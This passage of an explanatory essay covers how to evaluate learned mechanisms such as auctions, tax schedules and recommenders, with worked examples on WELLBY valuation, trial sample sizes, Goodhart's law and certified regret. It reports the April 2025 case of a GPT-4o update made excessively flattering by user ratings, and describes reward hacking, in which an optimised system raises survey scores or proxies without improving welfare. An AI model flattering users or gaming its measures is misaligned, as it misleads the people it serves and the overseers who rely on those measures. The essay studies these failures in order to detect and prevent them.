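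The Treasury bases the upper end on research into how much life satisfaction rises with income. It divides average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96, the estimated effect of the logarithm of income on life satisfaction, and gets £15,649. The central value of £13,000 is the midpoint of the two rounded figures. The range therefore shows how far two methods disagree, and the true value could lie outside it.

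An evaluator also has to adjust for time. The Treasury's formula raises the value in line with prices, and with real income per head to the power of 1.3. If prices had risen by 25% since 2019 and real income per head had not changed, the central value would be £16,250 and the mechanism's benefit £162.5 million. The 2021 guidance also discounts gains in later years at 1.5% a year, which takes about £1 million off the original £130 million. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) has since re-examined the government's approach to discounting, so evaluators should check the rate before using it.

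WELLBYs avoid one problem with adding up surplus, because a point counts the same for a rich person and a poor one. But they give no priority to people whose lives are going badly, since raising someone from 3 to 4 counts the same as raising someone from 7 to 8.

Asking people how their lives are going can give a different answer from asking what they would pay. Anglian Water, a British water company, commissioned a study that combined national survey answers with records of floods at its customers' homes. HM Treasury compares the study's values with those from surveys of what people would pay to reduce the risk of flooding.

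| Type of flood | Value from life satisfaction, per property | Value from stated willingness to pay, per property |
|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

The life satisfaction values are 28% to 127% higher. One explanation is that they come from people who had lived through a flood, while the other survey asked people to imagine a change in risk. According to the study, unobserved differences between flooded and dry households might also account for some of the effect.

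### The cost of precision

A gain of 0.1 points is hard to detect, because people's answers differ so much for other reasons. In national surveys the standard deviation of life satisfaction, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, is roughly 2. The number of people a trial needs in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With σ at 2 and δ at 0.1, the answer is about 6,300 people in each arm.

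| Difference to detect | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 250 |
| 0.2 points | 1,570 |
| 0.1 points | 6,300 |
| 0.03 points | 70,000 |

Most laboratory tests of mechanisms recruit far fewer people. A trial with 100 people in each arm can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more. In a worked example, HM Treasury uses 0.46 points as the effect of finding work on an unemployed person, excluding the effect of the extra income. A trial with 100 people in each arm would miss an effect of that size more often than not. The Treasury has "almost no confidence" in very small trials of fairly trivial interventions that rely on noisy measures.

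The last row of the table is roughly what a trial of Facebook might need. Based on the monthly figure from 2017, the median American user would want about $450 to give it up for a year, which is worth about 0.03 points of life satisfaction at the Treasury's rate. This is only a rough guide, because the Treasury does not expect the two methods to agree. Still, if a survey of a few thousand people finds no change in life satisfaction, that is weak evidence that a service is worthless to its users.

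Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking everyone the same question before the trial. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier answers cuts the requirement from 6,300 to about 4,000. Averaging many momentary reports from each person also helps, but it cannot remove the differences between people.

Even a trial with 6,300 people in each arm leaves a lot of uncertainty. If it found a gain of exactly 0.1 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.17. For the 50,000 people in the example, that is 3,000 to 17,000 WELLBYs, worth £39 million to £221 million at the central value. Disagreement about what a WELLBY is worth produces a narrower range.

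### Stretching the scale

All of these calculations assume that every step on the scale is the same size. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang challenged that assumption in their 2019 paper *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. A person who moves from 5 to 6 is more satisfied, but her answers can't show whether her gain is as large as that of someone who moves from 8 to 9. Researchers therefore have no obvious reason to prefer the reported numbers to any other set of numbers in the same order.

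Suppose everybody reports 5 under one mechanism, while under another half the people report 2 and half report 9.

| Answers | Mean | Mean of the square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports 5 | 5.0 | 2.24 |
| Half report 2, half report 9 | 5.5 | 2.21 |

Taking square roots keeps the answers in the same order but makes steps near the bottom larger than steps near the top. Moving from 2 to 3 adds 0.32, and moving from 8 to 9 adds 0.17. The unequal mechanism scores higher than the alternative on the original scale but lower on the new one.

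The ranking can reverse because the unequal mechanism produces more high scores and more low ones. If one mechanism had at least as many people at or above every point on the scale, no stretching of the scores could rank it lower. Bond and Lang set a stricter condition because two people who both answer 7 may not be equally happy. They re-examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and showed that plausible transformations could reverse the standard results.

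Defenders of happiness data reply that reversing a result often requires stretching the scale a lot. In the example, raising each score to a power reverses the result only when the power is below about 0.6. At a power of 0.6, a step from 2 to 3 is worth about 1.6 times as much as a step from 8 to 9. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argue in *How Much Can We Learn from Happiness Data?* that many possible reversals would require people to use the scale in an implausibly uneven way.

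Behaviour also provides some evidence. The OECD cites research showing that people dissatisfied with their jobs are more likely to quit, and people dissatisfied with their marriages are more likely to divorce. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald examined such decisions in three countries over four decades and found that people's chance of leaving falls in a fairly straight line as their satisfaction score rises. This suggests that people space the numbers evenly, but it doesn't prove it, because the link between feeling bad and leaving could itself be curved.

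Le-Yu Chen and colleagues propose comparing medians instead of means, because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. But medians are poorly suited to small effects. When people answer in whole numbers, a gain of 0.1 points will usually leave the median unchanged. The OECD offers more useful advice here. It recommends that statistics offices publish the spread of answers and the share of people who score 4 or below, as well as the mean. In the example, that share is zero under the equal mechanism and half under the unequal one, however the scale is spaced.

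The objection also applies to money, so it is not a reason to prefer money over surveys. In the earlier case of Asha and Ben, changing how much a pound counted at different incomes reversed the result. For either measure, an evaluator can report how much stretching it would take to change the result, and readers can judge whether that much stretching is plausible.

### When people use the scale differently

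The WELLBY also depends on a point on the scale meaning the same thing for everyone. Some people never give a 10, while others use the whole scale. A randomised trial spreads both kinds of people across its arms, so these habits largely cancel out when researchers compare averages. They matter more when an evaluator asks which group gained most, or when a planner uses the answers to decide whom to help.

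*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, a 2023 working paper by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, develops a correction for differences in how people use response scales. The researchers gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone, so any differences in the answers should come from how people use the scale. These differences were large and related to demographic characteristics. Correcting for them changed the results of some standard analyses and left others largely unchanged.

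Suppose Asha rates three calibration items at 4, 5 and 6, while Ben rates the same items at 2, 5 and 8. Ben's answers are spread three times as widely, so if each also uses the scale this way when rating their own life, a one-point rise for Asha means as much as a three-point rise for Ben. A planner who maximises uncorrected points would help Ben even if the same help would do Asha twice as much good.

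The correction assumes that people use the scale the same way for their own lives as for the calibration questions, which is hard to verify. It also does not resolve Bond and Lang's objection, because a common scale may still have unequal steps. Random assignment does not remove the bias if the mechanism itself changes how people use the scale. For example, a feed full of other people's holidays might raise a user's standard for a 10, so her score would fall even if her days felt the same.

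### Fading gains and missing answers

People often get used to changes in their lives. If the 0.1-point gain in the earlier example shrank steadily to nothing over the two years, it would produce 5,000 WELLBYs instead of 10,000. HM Treasury gives a hypothetical example of a support programme that costs £550 per person. The programme raises life satisfaction by 0.7 points during 12 weeks of meetings and by 0.5 points for the rest of the year. The average gain is 0.55 points, so a WELLBY costs £1,000. An evaluator who assumed the early gain lasted all year would have put the cost at £786.

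When a person's satisfaction score rises and then returns to its old level, she may have lost the benefit and no longer feel any better, or she may still feel better but have raised her standard for a good life. Reports of how she feels in the moment can help to separate the two, since they rely less on that standard. Adaptation to a loss is harder to interpret. Someone who has drifted away from her friends may report her old level of satisfaction after a year, although she is still worse off according to an objective-list theory.

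People who do not answer can distort a result more than people who adapt. Suppose 900 of an app's 1,000 users score 7 and the other 100 score 4, for an average of 6.7. A new ranking doesn't change anyone's life satisfaction, but it irritates the 100 unhappy users, who stop answering surveys. The average among those who still answer rises to 7.0, so the ranking appears to have produced a gain of 0.3 points, three times the effect in the WELLBY example.

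An evaluator can work out how much missing answers could affect the average by filling them all in first as 0 and then as 10. On this 11-point scale, if 1% of answers are missing, the two averages differ by 0.1 points, which is as large as the smallest gain that a trial of 12,600 people could detect. Researchers therefore gain more from following up with people who drop out, and reporting dropout separately for each arm, than from recruiting thousands of extra volunteers. Some people also answer without paying attention, so the OECD recommends checking for respondents who choose the top or bottom of the scale every time, even when a high score is good on one question and bad on another.

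### When the answer becomes the target

A developer could train a mechanism on survey answers, and some platforms already rank posts partly in this way. Because few users fill in surveys, the developer usually trains a model to predict the answers from behaviour, and the mechanism then maximises the predictions. Training can raise the score through any weakness in the survey. For example, the mechanism could raise the average answer without improving anyone's life by driving away dissatisfied users, timing the question to follow a cheerful video, or favouring people who use the whole scale.

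People may also change their answers to influence the outcome. The life satisfaction question has the advantage of not revealing which policy is under review, and HM Treasury suggests wellbeing surveys for cases where people asked about their willingness to pay might answer strategically. That advantage disappears once people learn that their answers decide who gets what. If a planner sends help to those with the lowest scores, everyone who wants help has a reason to report a low score. The question has no equivalent of the random offer that makes honest answers the best strategy in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

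OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and it acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that such ratings can favour more agreeable replies. Rating one reply is much narrower than judging one's life, but the case shows that people can reward a system for something that does not serve them.

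A planner can keep a second survey out of the training to check whether the mechanism improves welfare or only changes what people report. An outside body would run this survey some months later, with different questions, and would include people who had left the service or never used it. If answers improve on the training survey but not on the second one, the mechanism has probably learned to change what people report.

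## What can be proved about a learned mechanism

A survey score can stop reflecting welfare once developers train a mechanism to raise it. Mathematical proofs can show when a score must fail in this way and when it cannot. They can also put an upper limit on what participants could gain by misreporting. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to test, but its practical value depends on whether a real mechanism meets those assumptions.

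### When a score leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose score counts only some of them. More of any attribute makes the person better off, but resources are limited. The machine keeps changing the world to raise its score, and nobody revises how that score is calculated.

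Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention. The designers score only revenue and engagement, partly because well-being is hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the system gradually shifts attention from the second pair to the first.

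| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Welfare rises at first because the system began with very little revenue and engagement. After the second row, every gain in the score lowers welfare, which ends below its starting point. An evaluator who stopped at the second row would wrongly conclude that the score tracks welfare.

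Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under conditions of which two matter most, the same thing happens whichever attributes the designer leaves out and whatever route the machine takes. One is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less welfare and uses up more resources than the last. It fails if an hour spent on one activity always adds 2 units of welfare and an hour spent on another always adds 1. A score that counts only the first activity then leads to the best use of the time, although it ignores the second.

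The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. In the table, diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, so welfare never falls below 14.1. The proof that losses can exceed any given amount applies only if at least one omitted attribute can fall much lower. It also assumes that the machine raises its score as far as it can, so it does not cover a system that stops earlier.

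Two remedies follow from the model. The machine could keep the omitted attributes constant, in which case any gain in a suitably chosen score is a gain in welfare. Or the designer could revise the score regularly so that it always counts the attributes that currently add the most welfare for the resources they use. In the example, the designer should score revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then stop. Regular revision guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer checks. Both remedies require someone to track the attributes the score omits, which the designer may have left out because they were too hard to measure.

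### Proxies that cannot be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true goal. In their example, a robot cleans a house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom allows no such reversal, so it is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen.

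But this holds only if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean a room. One plan is to clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else. Another is to clean the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.5. The first plan scores higher than the second on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5) but is worth less to the owner (0.6 against 1.5).

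Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can choose from all possible ways of behaving, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true goal does or scores them all the same. Limiting the system to behaviour that scores well on the proxy doesn't help. Their proof covers a standard model of sequential decisions with a finite number of situations and actions. Learned auctions probably face a similar problem, since their networks output winning probabilities that can vary smoothly.

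The result is more favourable when the system chooses from a finite list. As long as the policies on the list do not all do the same thing, there is an unhackable proxy that does not exactly match the true goal's ranking but still prefers some policies to others. A planner who compares five fixed tax schedules is therefore safer than one who lets a network search through all possible schedules. But the proof constructs the proxy from the true goal, so it is little help to a planner who cannot state that goal.

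The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if that reversal would never arise in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition based on a policy already in use. The proxy must correlate with the true goal under that policy, and an optimised system counts as hacking its reward if it serves the true goal less well than that policy does. This is closer to what an evaluator needs to know, since the usual alternative to a learned mechanism is the existing one.

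### How much optimisation is safe

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to G among the options with the highest M.

Suppose a planner trains 10,000 candidate mechanisms and keeps the ten with the highest scores. The candidates' true effects on welfare differ by a few points, and most scores are accurate to within a point. But ten candidates exploit a fault in the simulator that adds 1,000 points to their scores, so the planner keeps those ten regardless of how they affect people. On average, they are no better than candidates picked at random if exploiting the fault is unrelated to welfare, and worse if exploiting it harms people.

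The outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but much more frequent than under the bell-shaped normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove results for light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors, assuming that the error is independent of the goal. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the goal has no upper limit, selecting ever higher scores raises the expected goal indefinitely. If the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, the expected goal returns to the average it had before any selection. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the opposite case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation remains useful.

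Errors in a welfare measure are unlikely to be independent of welfare. For example, a video feed that raises its score by encouraging compulsive use may harm users most where the score is most inflated. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) do not assume that the error is independent of the goal, which here is welfare. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting higher scores still raises the goal, even though the correlation between score and goal fades among the top-scoring options. They also construct a case in which errors are heavy-tailed and large ones tend to occur where the goal is low. In that case, pushing the score up drives the expected goal down to its minimum.

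El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for how selective a planner can safely be when errors have thick tails. If ρ is the correlation between score and goal across all options, the planner should select at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of them.

| Correlation between score and goal | Smallest fraction to select |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about half |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.99995 | 1% |

If the errors are normally distributed, the planner can be far more selective before the score stops being informative. With a correlation of 0.99, the approximation implies that this happens when the planner is choosing roughly the best option in 50 billion. A high correlation in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence that a score is safe to optimise, unless the evaluator also knows something about the extreme errors. These errors matter when training a neural network, which is a very selective search, but they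 are by definition hard to sample.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, networks that score a language model's answers in place of a human judge. They scored tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts and also searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors in them were too, although Kwa and colleagues expect that these errors were not independent of quality. They did not test any mechanism that allocates money or goods.

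Their proofs also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers often penalise a system for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. If errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a system can behave as before almost all the time and occasionally do something that scores extremely high. Its average score can then be as high as you like while the penalty stays close to zero and the true goal does not improve. A score with an upper limit, such as average life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, prevents this failure, but total surplus in pounds has no such limit. An upper limit does not help with attributes the score leaves out, however.

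The mechanism can also create large errors by changing the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple recommender whose suggestions alter its user's preferences, and find that optimising the measure can then harm the true goal. They argue that tests on a fixed dataset miss this, because the people in the dataset have already made their choices.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an optimiser that knows its environment well and pursues a fixed score for outcomes. They compare it with a machine that acts at random, such as an untrained robot that falls over, which is useless but harmless. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable optimiser produces catastrophic outcomes unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting its capability by the right amount avoids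 the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The argument is stronger for one of their own examples, a software agent that maintains the code for an energy grid, than for an auction that can only assign items and set prices, which has few ways to reach an extreme outcome.

### Measuring the incentive to lie

All these results concern the planner's score. Participants' incentives are easier to state exactly, because regret has a precise formula. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, write the regret of bidder i as

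regret = max over b of u(b, others) − u(v, others)

where v is her true value, b is any bid she could make, "others" stands for the other bids, and u is her gain, the value of what she wins minus what she pays.

Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and her rival bids 6. In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, and in a second-price auction she pays the rival's.

| Auction | Gain from bidding 10 | Gain from the best possible bid | Regret |
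|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0 | almost 4, by bidding just above 6 | almost 4 |
| Second-price | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Regret matters for welfare because some people are better at strategy than others. Curry and colleagues give the example of Boston's school assignment system, where some parents got better results by misreporting which schools they preferred, while others did not try. The city replaced it with a strategyproof system on grounds of fairness. A strategyproof mechanism also saves everyone the effort of working out what to report.

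### RegretNet

Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced RegretNet, the best-known neural network for designing auctions, in 2019. Its allocation output gives the probability that each bidder wins each item, and a final step keeps the probabilities for each item from adding up to more than 1. Its payment output charges each bidder a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the value she reports for her expected winnings, so an honest bidder never pays more than her expected winnings are worth to her.

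Training starts with bidders' values drawn at random from an assumed distribution. In the version that Curry and colleagues trained, the computer then looked for each bidder's best lie by changing her bid in 25 small steps, each in the direction that increased her gain. The improvement over honest bidding is an estimate of her regret. The network then changes its rules to reduce

loss = −revenue + λ × regret + (ρ/2) × regret²

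where λ and ρ set the size of the penalty and increase during training. With λ at 5, the value Curry and colleagues started from, a change that adds 0.02 to revenue and 0.01 to a bidder's regret raises the loss by about 0.03, so training rejects it.

The formula assumes that only one bidder lies at a time, but if regret is low on average across the whole range of values, honesty is also close to the best policy against dishonest rivals. This is because a rival's false bid looks exactly like an honest bid from someone with different values.

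A search for a profitable lie can miss one that exists. Suppose a bidder whose value is 10 gains 4 by telling the truth and slightly less with any bid close to 10. Because of a quirk in the network, she would gain 5.5 by bidding 2. A search that starts at 10 and moves in small steps stops there, because every small step makes her worse off, and it estimates her regret as zero. Her true regret is 1.5. Failing to find a profitable lie therefore doesn't prove that there is none.

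### Certified regret

Curry and colleagues replaced the search with a calculation that covers every possible lie. Most units in their network pass a number on unchanged if it is positive and output zero if it is not. The calculation uses a yes-or-no variable for each of these units to record which happens. Once all the variables have values, the network reduces to linear equations, and finding the bid with the highest gain is much easier.

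The full problem, with the yes-or-no variables left open, is an integer program. Standard software solves it by splitting it into cases and discarding any group that provably contains no better bid than the best found so far. When it finishes, no bid can earn more than the best one it has found. Curry and colleagues had to replace two smooth functions in RegretNet with versions made of straight-line pieces so that the integer program would represent the network exactly.

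They tested the method on the case that theorists have not fully solved, an auction with two bidders and two items, with each bidder's value for each item drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The learned auction earned an average revenue of 0.876, compared with 0.833 from the best separate auctions for each item. For the first bidder, the search estimated an average regret of 0.009, while the certified figure was 0.014. The search estimate was therefore about a third too low, even with 1,000 steps in this final test. In a simpler auction with one bidder and two items, the most profitable false bids were often far from the truthful ones, where a search in small steps would have trouble finding them.

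A regret of 0.014 is small when a bidder can gain at most 2 from the auction. But it is an average over 1,000 randomly drawn sets of values, and a few of these sets had a regret of about 0.1. Each certificate covers every lie one bidder could tell in one of these sets. Sets that were not drawn have no certificate, so the claim about the auction as a whole is still statistical.

For the simpler auction, with one bidder and two items, economists have proved that no strategyproof design can earn more than 0.55 on average when the bidder's values follow this distribution. The learned auctions earned between 0.568 and 0.593, which is possible only because they were not quite strategyproof. Curry and colleagues calculated these revenues assuming that the bidder tells the truth. If she lies when it benefits her, the seller may earn less.

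Solving time limits the method. Each certificate for the two-bidder auction took 13.9 seconds on average, so 1,000 certificates for one bidder would take nearly four hours. Larger auctions used a version of the network that was easier to certify, but most still took much longer.

| Bidders | Items | Average time per certificate | Average certified regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 seconds | 0.021 |
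| 3 | 3 | 72 seconds | 0.024 |
| 2 | 3 | 161 seconds | 0.034 |

More items give a bidder more ways to lie, so they slow the calculation more than extra bidders do. The reported times come from a desktop computer in 2020, and Curry and colleagues expected better solving techniques to reduce them. Even so, an advertising platform sells thousands of different items, far more than the auctions tested. The easier network also gave up the guarantee that honest bidders never overpay. Curry and colleagues instead penalised overpayment during training, and in the two-bidder, two-item auction, bidders overpaid in 4.6% of cases, by 0.0083 at most.

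### Mechanisms that are strategyproof by construction

Designers can avoid the need for certificates by using a network in which lying can never benefit the buyer. RochetNet does this for a single buyer by learning a menu. Each option is a bundle of items, or a chance of winning them, at a fixed price. The buyer reports her values, and the mechanism gives her the option best for her according to that report.

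Suppose a menu offers either of two books for 6 pounds, both for 9, or nothing for free. A buyer who values the books at 7 and 4 pounds gains 1 pound from buying the first book alone and 2 from buying both. If she tells the truth, she gets both. A lie can only get her another option from the same menu, and none of them is better for her. This argument holds for whatever bundles and prices training produces, so the mechanism is strategyproof even if training goes badly.

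With several bidders, two may choose the same item. The second-price auction solves this for a single item by, in effect, offering it to each bidder at the highest price anyone else has bid. Apart from ties, only one bidder wants it at that price. GemNet, a later network, extends the idea to several bidders and several items. It learns a menu for each bidder that depends only on the other bidders' bids, then adjusts the prices after training so that the bidders' choices do not conflict.

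Guaranteeing exact strategyproofness restricts the designs a network can use. Curry and colleagues note that RochetNet works only for one buyer, and that MyersonNet, a related network, works only for one item. RegretNet handles any number of buyers and items but is only approximately strategyproof.

### Welfare when everyone is still learning

Low regret gives participants little reason to lie, but it does not show that the outcome is good for them. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) proves a result about welfare. In its model, a planner pays an agent to choose certain actions, as when an insurer offers a client discounts. The agent's actions affect the planner and change the situation both will face later. Neither knows at the start how the environment works or what the other wants.

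The planner first tries different payments to find the smallest one that gets the agent to take each action. It then uses these payments to steer the agent while learning which actions are best overall. Welfare is the sum of what the planner and the agent receive, so the payments between them cancel out. Helou uses "regret" differently, to mean the total welfare lost compared with the best possible behaviour from the start. He proves that this loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

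The average loss per round can shrink slowly. If the total loss grows as the number of rounds to the power of 0.8, then ignoring constants and smaller factors, the average is about 0.16 after 10,000 rounds and 0.06 after a million. The people who live under a badly chosen rule in the early rounds may not be the ones who benefit later.

The proof also assumes that the agent learns a strategy close to its own best one, whatever payments the planner offers, and that every situation recurs often enough for the planner to learn from it. These assumptions suit software better than people, who may face a decision about health insurance once a year. The proof also counts only the welfare of the planner and the agent. In Helou's simulation, an agent learns to move quickly and pollute, and a simple subsidy for a cleaner route raises total welfare. The subsidy works because the model counts the pollution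 as a loss to the planner. If the pollution fell on outsiders instead, the same proof could hold while those outsiders became worse off.

### Revenue, known values and rational bidders

RegretNet and similar methods maximise the seller's revenue, which can conflict with the welfare of the people taking part. Suppose a seller offers one item to one buyer, whose value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller earns the most by charging 0.5, which brings in 0.25 on average. But half the time the buyer values the item at less than 0.5 and it goes unsold. At that price, the item creates an average value of 0.375, compared with 0.5 if the seller gave it away.

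The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which extends the second-price auction to several items, is strategyproof and maximises total surplus, the combined gain of everyone involved (Kuo, Curry and colleagues, 2020, *ProportionNet*). A planner who wants to maximise total surplus may therefore not need a learned auction. However, because the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction maximises total surplus, it also favours people with more to spend.

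Proofs about bidders also leave out people who do not bid. In online advertising, the bidders are companies and the items are chances to show someone an advertisement. Kuo and colleagues point out that RegretNet could show a job advertisement to a man much more often than to an equally qualified woman, even if no advertiser had a reason to lie. Audits have found gaps of this kind in real advertising systems. Kuo and colleagues' network, ProportionNet, adds a penalty when the chances of seeing a group of advertisements differ too much between similar people. If the permitted gap is 0.1 and a single job advertisement reaches the man with probability 0.7 and the woman with probability 0.4, the penalty applies to the excess of 0.2. The penalty discourages such gaps without ruling them out, and someone still has to decide which people count as similar.

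The revenue results also depend on knowing how bidders' values are distributed. If the seller in the example is wrong and the buyer's value never exceeds 0.4, a price of 0.5 never leads to a sale, and neither side gains. A network built to be strategyproof remains so despite this mistake, but RegretNet's average regret may not stay low, because it was trained and tested on values from the assumed distribution.

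Finally, zero regret means that a bidder cannot gain by lying, but this protects her only if she bids honestly. In the second-price auction with a rival bid of 6, a bidder who values the item at 10 might bid 5 out of habit, and an AI agent bidding for her might do the same. She would miss out on a gain of 4, and the item would go to someone who values it at 6.

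## Tests in simulated economies and in markets of AI agents

Proofs about auctions cover only how people bid. A tax can change how much people work, what they sell and when they earn, and no theorem covers all of these responses. Researchers therefore test taxes and other rules in simulated economies, where they can compare many of them without harming anyone.

### The AI Economist

The best-known test of this kind is the AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues published in its final form in 2022. In the main version, four simulated workers live on a 25-by-25 grid. They gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses from one unit of each. Each worker earns between 10 and 30 coins per house, depending on its fixed building skill. Moving, gathering, trading and building take effort. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each.

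At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year it shares the revenue equally among the workers. Each rate can be any multiple of 5% from 0 to 100%, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The planner can see coins and trades but not skill, so it can't directly tax the most skilled workers.

Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two objectives, equality times productivity and average utility weighted towards workers with lower incomes. They compared the results with no tax at all, with a version of the American federal income tax of 2018, and with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez derived in 2001:

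τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + αe)

Here τ is the tax rate on one more coin of income. G is how much the planner values a coin for people above that income, compared with a coin for the average person. α depends on how many people earn about that much relative to how many earn more. The elasticity of income, e, is the percentage by which income rises when workers keep 1% more of each extra coin. If G is 0.4, α is 1.5 and e is 0.87, the formula gives a rate of 31%. Raising e to 3 lowers the rate to 12%.

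Saez's formula gives the best tax for a simple economy in which each worker decides once how much to work and nobody's choice affects anyone else's. Zheng and colleagues first tried their method on such an economy, with 100 workers. The planner's tax rates were nearly the same as the formula's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. The method can therefore find the right answer where theorists already know it. This check did not test whether the world of wood and stone resembles a real economy.

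In that richer world, the learned taxes did better than Saez's formula on both objectives.

| Number of workers | Gain in weighted utility | Gain in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | more than 8% | more than 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The learned taxes also had the highest score in all six versions of the world, although in one version their lead over the American schedule on equality times productivity was not statistically significant. The gains were smaller with ten workers than with four. Two population sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect an 8% gain in an economy with millions of workers.

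The comparison with Saez was fair in at least one respect. A standard regression on the simulated workers' incomes put the elasticity at about 0.87, but Saez's formula produced the most welfare when the elasticity was set to about 3, and Zheng and colleagues used that value. In their earlier version, from April 2020, they used the regression estimate and reported a gain of 16% in equality times productivity. Other details also changed between the versions, so the stronger baseline may explain only part of the drop to 12%.

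### What the simulated workers learned

The regression misestimated the elasticity largely because the workers trade with each other. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the change directly affected only the most skilled worker. That worker then bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers lost income, though both earned far less than 204 coins. Saez's formula assumes there are no such effects.

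The workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another. Suppose a tax schedule takes 60% of the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20% of anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in tax, while one who earns all 200 in the first year pays 80. The most skilled workers alternated between high and low incomes under the learned tax, but not under the American schedule, whose rates rise with income. The learned tax lost revenue as a result but still raised more than the others.

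Nobody programmed this behaviour, and an evaluator would hope to discover responses like it before a tax takes effect. But the workers could only find loopholes that existed in the simulation. Zheng and colleagues gave them no way to hide income and fixed each worker's skill for the whole run. Real taxpayers can under-report, retrain, retire or move abroad, and any of these responses could still cause a tax to fail even if it worked despite ten years of simulated avoidance.

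### The learned rates and the human players

Tacchetti and colleagues report that the learned tax took more than 50% of extra income at every level and up to 80% from lower earners. They point out that few governments would consider such rates and that voters would be unlikely to accept a tax that falls more heavily on people with less. However, every worker received an equal share of the revenue, so a low earner could face a high rate and still gain overall. Zheng and colleagues describe the shape of the schedule rather than its level. On average, the highest rates applied to incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest to the ranges on either side.

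Zheng and colleagues say they cannot offer an intuitive explanation of these schedules. When they repeated the training in the same world with the same objective, they got similar rates. When they changed the map, the number of workers or the objective, the rates usually changed a good deal. The training is therefore reliable, but each schedule suits one world, and a government would have to know which simulated world was closest to its own.

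The April 2020 version included a test with people. Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to play in groups of four. Each group played four five-minute games, one under each tax, in random order. Players earned $5 plus a bonus that depended on their coins and effort, which came to $11.26 on average for about half an hour. The learned tax was a fixed schedule, chosen from those that had done well with simulated workers.

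On equality times productivity, the learned tax did about as well as Saez's, and the only alternative it beat by a statistically significant margin was having no tax. On welfare weighted towards the players with the fewest coins, it beat all three alternatives. Tacchetti and colleagues call these results "somewhat equivocal".

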